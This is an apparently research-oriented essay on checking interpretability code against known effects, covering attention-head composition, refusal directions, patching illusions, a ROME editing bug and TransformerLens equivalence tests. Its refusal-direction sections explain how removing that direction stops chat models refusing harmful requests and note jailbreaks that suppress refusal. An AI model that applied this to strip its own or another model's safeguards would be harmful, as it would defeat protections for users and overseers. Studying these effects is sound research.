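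Correct code might even pass less often than the faulty code. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, recomputed the composition score for a two-layer attention-only model. Only one of the model's two strongest previous-token heads had a large score with its strongest induction head, and many unrelated pairs had fairly large scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that correct code shows the expected link clearly 80% of the time and the faulty code 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, so a pass lowers the odds that the code is correct from 4:1 to about 3.4:1.

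If a developer used the original diagram as the expected answer, a correct library would appear to fail because it would show the extra composition. The developer might then look for a bug that didn't exist.

A tidy diagram does not by itself indicate a bug. Yamagiwa and colleagues propose a different measure, the projection kernel, which ignores the size of the weights and compares only the directions one head writes with those another reads. It gave large values for both previous-token links and small values for all the other pairs they plotted. They criticize the composition score because a few directions with large weights can dominate it, and because it changes when researchers rewrite the weights in an equivalent form.

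Their main test on GPT-2 small, however, has the same weakness as an induction-head control. They rank 9,504 pairs of heads by each measure and check how well the ranking favours 36 heads with known roles in one task. For connections to keys, the projection kernel scores 0.451 and the composition score 0.352, where 1 is perfect. The researchers acknowledge that the composition score may detect real relationships that their list of known heads leaves out. A measure could do well on this test by hiding everything except familiar circuits, as the faulty norm did, at least for induction.

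A much simpler test would almost certainly have caught the bug. It consists of filling the factors with random numbers, multiplying them out in full, computing the norm directly, and comparing it with the library's result. For independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared norm of a product is the product of all the dimensions along the chain. These are 768, 64, 768, 64 and 768 for Q₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁, and 64, 768, 64, 768 and 64 for the reordered product. The expected squared norms therefore differ by a factor of 768 ÷ 64 = 12, and the norms by a factor of about 3.5, which is too large to be rounding error. The test requires no trained model and no knowledge of induction.

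The comparison has to use full multiplication as its reference. The random-matrix average that the authors subtracted from their scores would not have helped if it came from the same routine, because it would have been too small by the same factor. The comparison also needs some non-symmetric matrices. If A and B are both symmetric, BA is the transpose of AB and has the same norm, so the faulty shortcut would have given the right answer in every test that used only identity or other symmetric matrices.

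## Recovering linear feature directions

A library can find induction heads by reading attention patterns. Recovering a linear direction instead tests the library's routines for reading and changing the residual stream. With a refusal direction, the result is easy to see because a chat model starts refusing harmless requests or stops refusing dangerous ones. But a direction can be noticeably wrong and still have nearly the same effect.

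### From two averages to a direction

To find a refusal direction, the developer records the residual-stream vector h at a chosen layer and token for harmful and harmless requests. The difference of means is

**r = average h for harmful prompts − average h for harmless prompts**

Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector r̂. There are three common ways to test it:

- Adding it replaces h with h + αr̂, where α sets the strength. The model should then refuse harmless requests.
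- Removing it replaces h with h − (h·r̂)r̂, where the dot product h·r̂ measures how much of h lies along r̂. The model should then stop refusing harmful requests.
- Classifying with it means computing h·r̂ for new prompts, which should be higher for the harmful ones.

The first two tests change what the model does. The third shows only that the two groups can be told apart at that point in the network.

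### The refusal direction

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. At each layer, they computed the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then tested each of these directions on a separate set of harmful instructions and kept the best. In an early write-up, they used 512 prompts of each kind and noted that 32 also worked well. Removing the direction throughout the network suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless ones.

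Other researchers now use this result much like a positive control. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted the direction again in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using different prompts. It added and removed the direction as sanity checks before measuring how closely the models' activations aligned with it.

Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, repeated the experiment on a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals of new harmful requests, but removing a random direction, as a negative control, did not. Leung had first tried another model but could not test it.

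A random direction is a weak baseline, at least for removal. In a residual stream with 768 dimensions, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/768 of a vector's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A stronger baseline would be the difference in mean activations between harmless prompts on two topics, which the model probably uses.

### Eleven directions that all cause refusal

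Later work has complicated the claim that refusal has a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions, and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, though several pairs were close to perpendicular.

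Adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse most prompts. The researchers built a test set on which each unmodified model refused exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones. They then added each of the 11 directions to three models. In 30 of the 33 cases, the model refused at least 90% of both kinds of prompt. The refusals differed mainly in wording. For instance, adding the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that the model isn't human. A library that mixed up its prompt files and computed the wrong one of these directions would therefore usually pass the adding test.

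Removal was much more selective. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective of the 11 | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Safety direction, closest to Arditi's | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Direction from a mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

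Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common component but also have distinct parts. The low figures for the safety direction mean that correct code could fail the check on a varied set of prompts. The researchers report that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but refusal rates of 30 to 50% remained for incomplete, indeterminate and similar requests. They add that part of the drop in safety refusals was expected, because they had chosen prompts that the model already refused.

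*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two other revisions, both from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones in which any direction can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction, read at the instruction, from a refusal direction, read at a token after it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A library that reads a few tokens too early might return the harmfulness direction and label it refusal.

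### How wrong a direction can be and still pass

Suppose a bug produces a unit vector r′ whose cosine with the correct r̂ is 0.9. Adding αr′ moves the activation 0.9α along r̂, which is 90% of the intended shift. For removal, if the activation has an amount s along r̂ and nothing else that overlaps with r′, its dot product with r′ is 0.9s. Subtracting 0.9s times r′ then lowers the amount along r̂ by 0.9 × 0.9s, which is 81% of s.

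The table extends this to other cosines. The last column assumes that the two groups are four standard deviations apart along r̂, with the same spread in every direction, and that the classifier's threshold is halfway between them.

| Cosine with the correct direction | Push kept when adding | Component taken out when removing | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 97.7% |
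| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 96.4% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 49% | 91.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 84.1% |
| 0.036 (typical random direction, 768 dimensions) | 3.6% | 0.1% | 53% |

In practice the adding test is even more lenient, because researchers choose the strength α by looking at the result. Joad and colleagues searched a short list of strengths, such as 5, 10, 20, 30 and 60, for the smallest that produced at least 90% refusal on harmful prompts without too many refusals of benign ones. A direction with cosine 0.9 to the correct one needs a strength only 11% higher, which is less than the gap between any two values on that list. The higher strength would not look suspicious either, since the strengths they chose ranged from 2.5 for Llama to 100 for Gemma. Even a cosine of 0.5 can be offset by doubling α, although the activation then moves 1.7 times as far perpendicular to the correct direction as along it.

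This is why a layer-indexing mistake can survive the check. The refusal directions of neighbouring layers probably have high cosine similarity. And if the library writes to the same wrong layer that it reads from, the direction is correct for the layer where it is used, and only its label is wrong. If the layer bug in the earlier odds example passed 90% of the time instead of 10%, a pass would raise the odds only from 4:1 to about 4.2:1.

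### Numbers that would make the check stricter

A developer who reports only that refusal went up or down throws away most of the available evidence. Three numbers would catch more errors.

The first is the layer where the direction works best. Arditi and colleagues selected layer 12 for Llama-3-8B, at the fifth token from the end, and Joad and colleagues found the same layer and position in their sweep for removal. But for Qwen-7B, the two teams selected layers 17 and 14. They used different prompts, so the difference doesn't mean either had a bug. A developer who wants to use the layer number as a strict test has to copy the original prompts and selection rule, and should compare results at every layer, not only the selected one.

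The cosine with a released vector is more sensitive. With the same weights, prompts, layer and token, correct code should reproduce the vector almost exactly, and 0.9 would be a clear failure. With new prompts, sampling error alone lowers the cosine. Let D be the true distance between the two group averages, S the typical distance of one activation from its group's average, and n the number of prompts per group. Two independent estimates of the direction then have a cosine of roughly

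**D² ÷ (D² + 2S²/n)**

If S equals D, this is 0.94 for 32 prompts and 0.996 for 512. A developer who draws 32 fresh prompts could easily mistake a small bug for sampling error.

The third number is the size of the effect at a strength fixed in advance. Differences between directions are hard to see when refusal rates are near 100%, so the most useful strengths are those at which the model refuses about half the time. Removing the direction needs a separate number, because removal has no strength to tune and the component it removes shrinks with the square of the cosine.

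### Sentiment in an untrained network

Researchers have also reported linear directions for sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative). Sentiment is partly visible in the words of a review, so a classifier may succeed even on activations from an untrained network. The same might well be true of harmful and harmless prompts, which also differ in vocabulary. But an untrained network doesn't refuse anything, so it can't pass the tests that add or remove the refusal direction.

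*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested an untrained BERT on 300 film-review sentences. In addition to using a probe, the researchers averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of a sentence, found the main axes along which these averages varied, and correlated each axis with the sentiment label. Some correlations were nominally significant (p < 0.05). The researchers deliberately didn't correct for the number of tests, as in the original fish study, and they don't expect these correlations to survive a correction. At that threshold, a search over ten axes in each of 12 layers would give about six false positives. A correction doesn't remove the probe's above-chance accuracy in the same way, because that signal is real.

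Comparisons of this kind became well known through saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by its apparent importance to a classifier's decision. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some of these maps still look plausible after the classifier's weights are randomised. A map that outlines the bird in a photograph looks right to a person even if the classifier has learned nothing about birds. Researchers have since reported similar results for other methods, including sparse autoencoders.

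The paper proposes turning the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained model and on B randomised copies, then computes

**p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained model) ÷ (B + 1)**

The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 random copies and 0.0099 with 100. The researchers tried the test on sentiment with 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable.

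This makes a sentiment probe on BERT a poor positive control. If a library silently failed to load the trained weights, the probe could still score well above 50%, giving the developer no reason to suspect a problem.

The choice of what to randomise also matters. In a third experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations on their names. They kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and the activations after the last random layer still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers outperformed the random ones by about 25 standard deviations of the random results. Because the embeddings already contained much of this geography, randomising them as well would have tested what the whole model had learned, rather than what the later layers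 added.

Some false results survive any such test. In the paper's example, two components, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts the output perfectly, as does one that mentions only B, and both would easily beat a random network. A researcher has to intervene to tell them apart, for example by setting A to 1 when X is 0. The output is then 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the explanations.

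The test is also poor at catching wrong layer labels. If code reads layer 6 but labels it layer 5, it makes the same error in the trained model and all the random copies, so the trained model can still score higher. The test is better at catching errors that inflate every score, such as test labels leaking into the probe's training data, because the random copies then score highly too.

### An edit through an unused route

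Interventions have a weakness of their own, even when the code is correct. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied activation patching along a single direction. Instead of replacing a component's whole activation, the experimenter replaces only the part that lies along a unit vector v:

**patched activation = original + (source·v − original·v) v**

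They illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input through three hidden units. The first unit receives the input but has no connection to the output. The second is always 0, but it connects to the output with a weight of 2. The third carries the input to the output. The table shows the results of trying to change the output from 1 to 5.

| Run | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
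|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the third unit | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along an equal mix of the first and second | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches succeed completely. The last one works because the first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which the network never uses. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the mixed direction carries the input.

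Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information about the position of the repeated name to the residual stream, and later heads read it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between them, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues looked for this information inside that MLP using distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by gradient descent. They measured the percentage by which a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% would erase the preference, and a larger one would reverse it.

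| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the correct name |
|---|---|
| Learned direction in the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% |
| Same direction without the part that the main name-copying heads cannot read | 127.5% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |

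The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a 768-dimensional stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on its output. Most of the patch's effect depended on the part of the direction that lay in this disconnected space. Overfitting doesn't explain the result, since the test sentences used new names and templates. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices.

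Difference-of-means directions in the residual stream are less prone to this problem, because everything the model computes at a token passes through the stream, so no earlier component can bypass the patch. The residual-stream results still show how lenient the check is. The researchers derived a second direction in the residual stream from the gradient of the later heads' attention. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was only 0.78, but patching along it also reversed the preference on average, with a score of 111.5%.

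### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction will often have a disconnected part too.

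Wu and colleagues' main example is the third hidden unit in the small network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct direction. Wu and colleagues remove its disconnected part and patch along what is left. The output moves from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction appears to fail the test.

This calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a unit vector, and after rescaling the output is 5 again. The original argument still fails, because the mixed direction also passes the rescaled test. The network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part turns both directions into the same vector. The test therefore doesn't separate the correct direction from the mixed one in this network, though for a different reason than the one Wu and colleagues give. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that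 the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden units swaps the two directions' roles. They point out that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the activations of separate components.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Their own work on another model had reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had reasonably defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so patching a single component matters if it removes nearly half of the preference, even if it rarely changes the answer. However, patching the whole MLP slightly increased the preference for the correct name. This is stronger evidence against their result, because it is hard to explain if the MLP normally carries the signal.

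In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) cite the case as a warning that a successful edit may not identify the model's normal mechanism. For edits in general, they recommend comparing each edit with edits that should do nothing and with other edits of the same size, using replacement values that occur naturally, and measuring side effects.

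The illusion can itself serve as a known effect. A library that correctly implements directional patching should find a strong effect when patching the learned MLP direction, a much weaker one when the direction's disconnected part is removed, and one slightly below zero when patching the whole MLP. Reproducing all three results tests more of the code than reproducing a single successful edit, and a developer who expects the third result is less likely to mistake the first for a discovery.

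## A code error in the ROME model editor

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one fact in a language model by altering one of its weight matrices. For example, an edit can make a model that placed the Space Needle in Seattle place it in Paris. For about two years, the released code didn't match the published formula. This mismatch caused failures that researchers blamed on the method or on how models store facts, while the standard test still gave near-perfect scores.

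### An editor built to test a theory

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) began with a form of activation patching. They added noise to the embeddings of a sentence's subject, such as "The Space Needle", and then restored one clean activation at a time. Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. MLPs seemed to matter much more there than attention.

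The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject. If so, changing the weights of one such MLP should change a fact, and they used ROME to test this. They described ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge rather than a practical way to update models, and noted that it edits only one fact at a time.

Other researchers soon adopted ROME. The forum post *But is it really in Rome* called the paper one of the most influential in its part of the alignment community, but described many limitations of the edits. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used ROME to test which matrices in a different architecture can hold an edited fact. It also cited evidence that activation patching does not always identify the best places to edit.

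### Keys, values and the update

An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. ROME treats W as a lookup table. The vector that enters W at the subject's last token is the key, k, and the output, Wk, is the value. The key represents the subject, and the value represents the information the model retrieves about it.

The key for "Space Needle" varies with the words before it. Meng and colleagues therefore put 50 short random texts in front of the subject, one at a time, and average the resulting keys. Call this average k̄. They then use gradient descent to find a value v that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced it. The published update makes W return v for k̄:

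**new W = W + (v − Wk̄)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀk̄)**

C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually vary, and its inverse helps limit the effect on other facts. The numerator is a column times a row, so the change has rank one. The denominator is a number that scales the change. Multiplying the new W by k̄ cancels the last two factors and leaves Wk̄ + (v − Wk̄) = v, as intended.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the released code computes something else. With k₀ for the key of the plain prompt, without any prefix, the code's update is

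**new W = W + (v − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀk₀)**

The code uses the unprefixed key instead of the averaged one in two places, the subtraction and the end of the denominator. This mistake is easy to make because one function computes the averaged key, while another computes the value and reads the key again from the plain prompt. Both keys have the same shape and represent the same subject, so the code doesn't crash.

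Usually the two keys are similar and the mismatch does little harm, but it can make the update much too large when they are nearly perpendicular. Suppose C is the identity matrix, k̄ = (1, 0) and k₀ = (0.01, 1). The published denominator is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The code's denominator is 1 × 0.01 + 0 × 1 = 0.01, so for the same required change r in the value, the code makes an update 100 times as large. The table shows how far each update moves the output for three keys.

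| Key | Published formula | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| Subject without a prefix, (0.01, 1) | 0.01r | r |
| Subject averaged over prefixes, (1, 0) | r | 100r |
| Some other word, (0.2, 0.9) | 0.2r | 20r |

The faulty update is exactly right for the plain prompt, which the standard test uses, but very wrong for almost everything else. By the same algebra, the code sends k₀ exactly to v for any C and any pair of keys, as long as the denominator isn't zero, so the bug made the standard test easier to pass.

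### Facts that seemed to break the model

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli first reported trouble with ROME in January 2024, in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. They made up to 1,000 edits in a row to GPT-2 XL and to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The edits came from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset of 21,919 false statements. ROME's edits almost always succeeded until a single edit, somewhere between about the 100th and the 1,000th, ruined the model. The model lost the earlier edits, failed at ordinary language tasks and could no longer be edited.

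The researchers called these "disabling edits". As a control, they applied each one to a fresh model to see whether the damage came from accumulated changes. The fresh model broke too, and its edited weights had moved about 400 times as far as after a normal edit. They concluded that disabling edits were "a fundamental limitation of ROME". MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers, had no such single-edit failures. The researchers conjectured that this was because models store a fact in several layers. A simpler explanation may be that MEMIT's formula has no denominator of this kind.

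A month later, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, edited every CounterFact statement separately. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. A single ROME edit caused a collapse in 77 cases on GPT-2 XL, 85 on GPT-J and 21 on Llama-2-7B. The usual measures of side effects did not detect these collapses. After an edit that reassigned an Apple product to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL had a perfect score for leaving unrelated facts alone, although its perplexity had risen from 68 to 6,275. The team then built a benchmark, HardEdit, from 469 edits designed to resemble the ones that caused collapse.

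Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *WilKE*, called the same spikes "toxicity flash" and proposed that they occur when a fact is stored in an earlier layer than the one ROME edits. Their patching experiments seemed to support this, placing recall of the affected facts in the first five layers of GPT-2 XL. They built a new editor that chooses a layer for each fact, and it outperformed the existing methods.

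The rarity of the collapses helps to explain why nobody had noticed them earlier. On GPT-J, 85 of 21,919 edits caused a collapse, or about 1 in 258. A random run of 100 edits would have a 32% chance of including at least one, and a run of 1,000 would have a 98% chance. Meng and colleagues had tested 7,500 single edits on GPT-2 XL and 2,000 on GPT-J. If the bad cases were evenly spread, those tests included about 26 collapses on GPT-2 XL and 8 on GPT-J, too few to noticeably change an average. Yang and colleagues found no collapses on zsRE, the other standard dataset.

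### Replications that shared the code

Three teams had now seen the effect, in up to three models each. Their agreement ruled out some explanations, such as a mistake in one team's scripts. But it could hardly distinguish a flaw in the method from a flaw in the code, because the teams were not running independent versions of ROME. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli used the default code released by ROME's creators. Yang and colleagues used an editing library called EasyEdit, which evidently had the same mismatch, since it accounts for the collapses they found. Hu and colleagues' version very probably had it too, because their harmful edits show the same pattern, with subjects such as "Germany", "Xbox" and "iPhone" at the start of the prompt.

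A team that runs the faulty code will see the collapse whether the cause is the bug or something deeper. Each new report from such a team therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1 between the two explanations, so more reports do little to show which is right. A team that wrote its own version from the published equation would have got a different result, which would have pointed to the code as the cause.

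Checking a single edit could also have exposed the mismatch. The published method requires the new W to return v for the averaged key, so a developer can multiply the new W by that key and compare the result with v. The released code fails this check whenever the two keys differ appreciably, and in the collapse cases the result is very far from v.

Gupta and colleagues write in *Rebuilding ROME* that they spent a long time on the mathematics, found no reason for such large updates, and only then turned to the code.

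### Scores before and after the correction

They tested two repairs. One uses the averaged key throughout, as the paper specifies, and the other uses the unprefixed key throughout. The table gives their results on GPT-J for the same 5,000 CounterFact edits, made first on separate copies of the model and then one after another on a single copy. The overall score combines success on the edited prompt, success on paraphrases and preservation of related facts.

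| Measure | Released code | Averaged key throughout | Unprefixed key throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate edits, success rate | 99.92% | 99.74% | 99.90% |
| Separate edits, overall score | 89.32 | 92.22 | 91.42 |
| Successive edits, success rate | 62.43% | 97.92% | 99.94% |
| Successive edits, overall score | 57.53 | 80.20 | 75.64 |

Both repairs prevented the sudden collapse, so the code only had to use the same key everywhere. On separate edits, the success rate was slightly higher with the bug (0.9992) than with the published formula (0.9974). Used as a positive control, one successful edit therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9974 ÷ 0.9992, or about 0.998, and is no evidence that the code is correct. The Frobenius norm error was similar, in that the faulty program reproduced the known result at least as well as the correct one.

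The overall score for separate edits would not have revealed the error either. Meng and colleagues had published 91.5 for GPT-J, which lies between the 89.32 and 92.22 in the table. On GPT-2 XL, the released code scored 89.35 and the corrected code 89.18. The difference became obvious only when researchers used ROME to make many edits in a row, which its creators had neither tested in that paper nor recommended.

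### Why only some facts caused a collapse

The mismatch was present in every edit, yet fewer than 1 in 250 caused a collapse. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same coding error and explained why collapses were rare. They split the update into its numerator and denominator. On GPT-J, the average denominator was 0.04 for edits that caused collapse and 12.78 for normal ones, while the numerators differed by less than a factor of two.

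In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits had a subject that was a single token at the very start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and its key differs from those of later tokens. At the layer that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, the keys of first tokens were on average 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. A random prefix moves the subject away from the first position, so k̄ is an ordinary key while k₀ is anomalous. Subjects later in the prompt have ordinary keys with or without a prefix.

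The researchers tested this by removing the start token that Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B normally add to every input. These models had not collapsed under the edits that broke the GPT models, but all three did without the token. A developer who runs GPT-2 with an added start token, as TransformerLens does by default, might therefore never see the problem. The 21 collapses of the unmodified Llama-2-7B, which involve subjects that end in a full stop, remain unexplained.

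The first-token account may also explain part of the advantage of Hu and colleagues' new editor. In GPT-2 XL, the keys of first tokens look much like other keys until about layer 8, and ROME edits layer 17. Editing a layer before the keys diverge would avoid the tiny denominator, regardless of where the model stores the fact.

The two accounts agree on the error and the main repair, but disagree about how much the repair solves. *Rebuilding ROME* treats disabling edits as an artefact of the implementation that the averaged key fixes. Yang and colleagues found that edits no longer ruined the model when the code used the averaged key throughout, with the worst perplexity on GPT-J's collapse cases falling from 25,909 to 52, close to the unedited model's 49. But the corrected code usually failed to insert these facts, succeeding in only 5% of the collapse cases on GPT-2 XL and 31% on GPT-J. The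 same happens in the small example above, where the published formula moves the output for the plain prompt by only 0.01r.

Failures this rare barely affect an average. A random set of 5,000 edits would contain about 19 of GPT-J's collapse cases, and if 69% of those failed, there would be 13 failures. The corrected code's success rate of 99.74% also corresponds to 13 failures in 5,000. The collapse cases could therefore explain nearly all of the remaining errors, though the two teams may have measured success slightly differently.

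To remedy this, Yang and colleagues also added a random prefix when testing the edited model. Success on the collapse cases then rose to 100% for both GPT models, though paraphrases still worked only 17% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 33% on GPT-J. Using the unprefixed key throughout would suit the plain prompt better, but the keys of first tokens are so similar that an edit to one subject might affect others in the same position.

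### Slow damage after the repair

The correction removed the sudden collapse but not the gradual decline. With the averaged key used throughout, GPT-J's score for preserving related facts was 80.62 when edits were made separately and 59.52 after 5,000 successive edits. Gupta and colleagues call this decline an inherent limitation of ROME. They had earlier called disabling edits fundamental too, but the newer claim has better evidence, because later work finds similar damage with editors that use other formulas.

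In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 successive edits with each of four editors, including ROME and MEMIT. The norm of the edited matrices grew every time, while the rest of the model stayed fixed. After 2,000 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the residual-stream vectors at layer 40 were about half their original length. Simple classifiers trained to identify which layer a vector came from also began to assign vectors from the edited model to the wrong layers.

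Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, identified two causes of degradation. One is overfitting. GPT-2 XL assigned an average probability of 39% to facts it had learned before editing, but 98% to facts inserted by a batch version of ROME. The other is the growing norm of the edited matrix, which lets the edited layers outweigh the rest of the model. Their editor, ENCORE, stops optimising once the new answer is the most likely one and penalises growth in the norm. They report 10,000 successive edits without loss of performance on six standard language tasks.

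Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that 10,000 edits with MEMIT raised the norm of one GPT-J matrix from 106 to 20,947. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem to adding each update to the weights, which lets noise build up. It proposes multiplying the weights by rotation-like matrices instead, which preserves the norm. AlphaEdit restricts updates to directions that should not affect existing knowledge. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that researchers can only estimate those directions from a sample, so some damage still occurs and accumulates.

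A developer who tests a new ROME implementation on thousands of successive edits should therefore expect some decline even if the code is correct. They can check the implementation by comparing its score with the corrected version's score on the same edits, such as the 80.20 on GPT-J.

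## Matching the original model's numbers exactly

The most direct way to test a library's code is to compare it with other code that should compute the same thing. In an equivalence test, a developer gives the same tokens to the library and to the original model, and checks that their outputs differ by no more than rounding error. This requires no published finding about the model. It can also catch faults that a test based on a known effect misses, such as errors in layers after the last induction head.

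Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens contained their own transformer, and developers had to map every supported architecture onto it. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls any divergence from the Hugging Face code a latent source of bugs. Even GPT-2 needed a correction, and the version 2 release notes list a change to match Hugging Face's GPT-2 "exactly". Version 3, released in April 2026, runs the original Hugging Face model and uses an adapter for each architecture to attach hooks in the right places.

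### Rounding error or a bug

Two correct programs rarely agree to the last digit, because computers round after each operation and the programs may add numbers in a different order. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* lists the differences that its maintainers consider normal for a single run of the model:

| Number format and attention code | Normal largest difference |
|---|---|
| float32, plain attention | under 0.00005 (0.0001 or more is suspicious) |
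| float32, PyTorch's optimised attention | under 0.0005 |
| bfloat16, plain attention | under 0.01 |

A small bug can cause differences below these limits. The maintainers therefore recommend repeating a doubtful comparison in float64. The relative rounding error is about 2⁻²⁴ in float32 and 2⁻⁵³ in float64, so differences due to rounding should shrink by a factor of about 2²⁹, or 540 million, but a wrong constant or a missing term produces nearly the same difference in both formats.

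The number format also determines which bugs the first comparison can reveal. Many models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its queries and keys, and they differ in which numbers they pair. According to the change log in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, the library read the setting for this pairing but never applied it in one of its attention routines. The resulting error on GLM-4.7-Flash was about 0.005, which is 50 times the default tolerance of 0.0001 in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.component_benchmark module* but only half the error the maintainers consider normal in bfloat16.

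Mixture-of-experts models are harder to test because they send each token only to the few sub-networks with the highest scores. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to different sub-networks, which makes the outputs differ much more. For Mixtral in half precision, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the absolute error in the logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. A tolerance loose enough to pass correct code on such a model would also pass some code with bugs.

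### What the verification compares

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* divides the verification of a text model into four main phases:

1. The first compares the wrapped model with the raw Hugging Face model.
2. The second compares it with the library's older implementation, using unprocessed weights.
3. The third repeats that comparison after the library has rewritten the weights into a form that is easier to analyse.
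4. The fourth uses GPT-2 Medium to score the text that the model generates.

TransformerLens' *Contributing* sets the pass marks at 100% for the first phase and 75% for the second and third phases, which also require matching logits and loss. A low text score only adds a note to the model's entry.

If the outputs disagree, the developer compares activations layer by layer to find where the difference begins. An off-by-one error in reading Hugging Face's list of hidden states would almost certainly show up in this comparison, because a layer normally changes the residual stream by far more than 0.0001.

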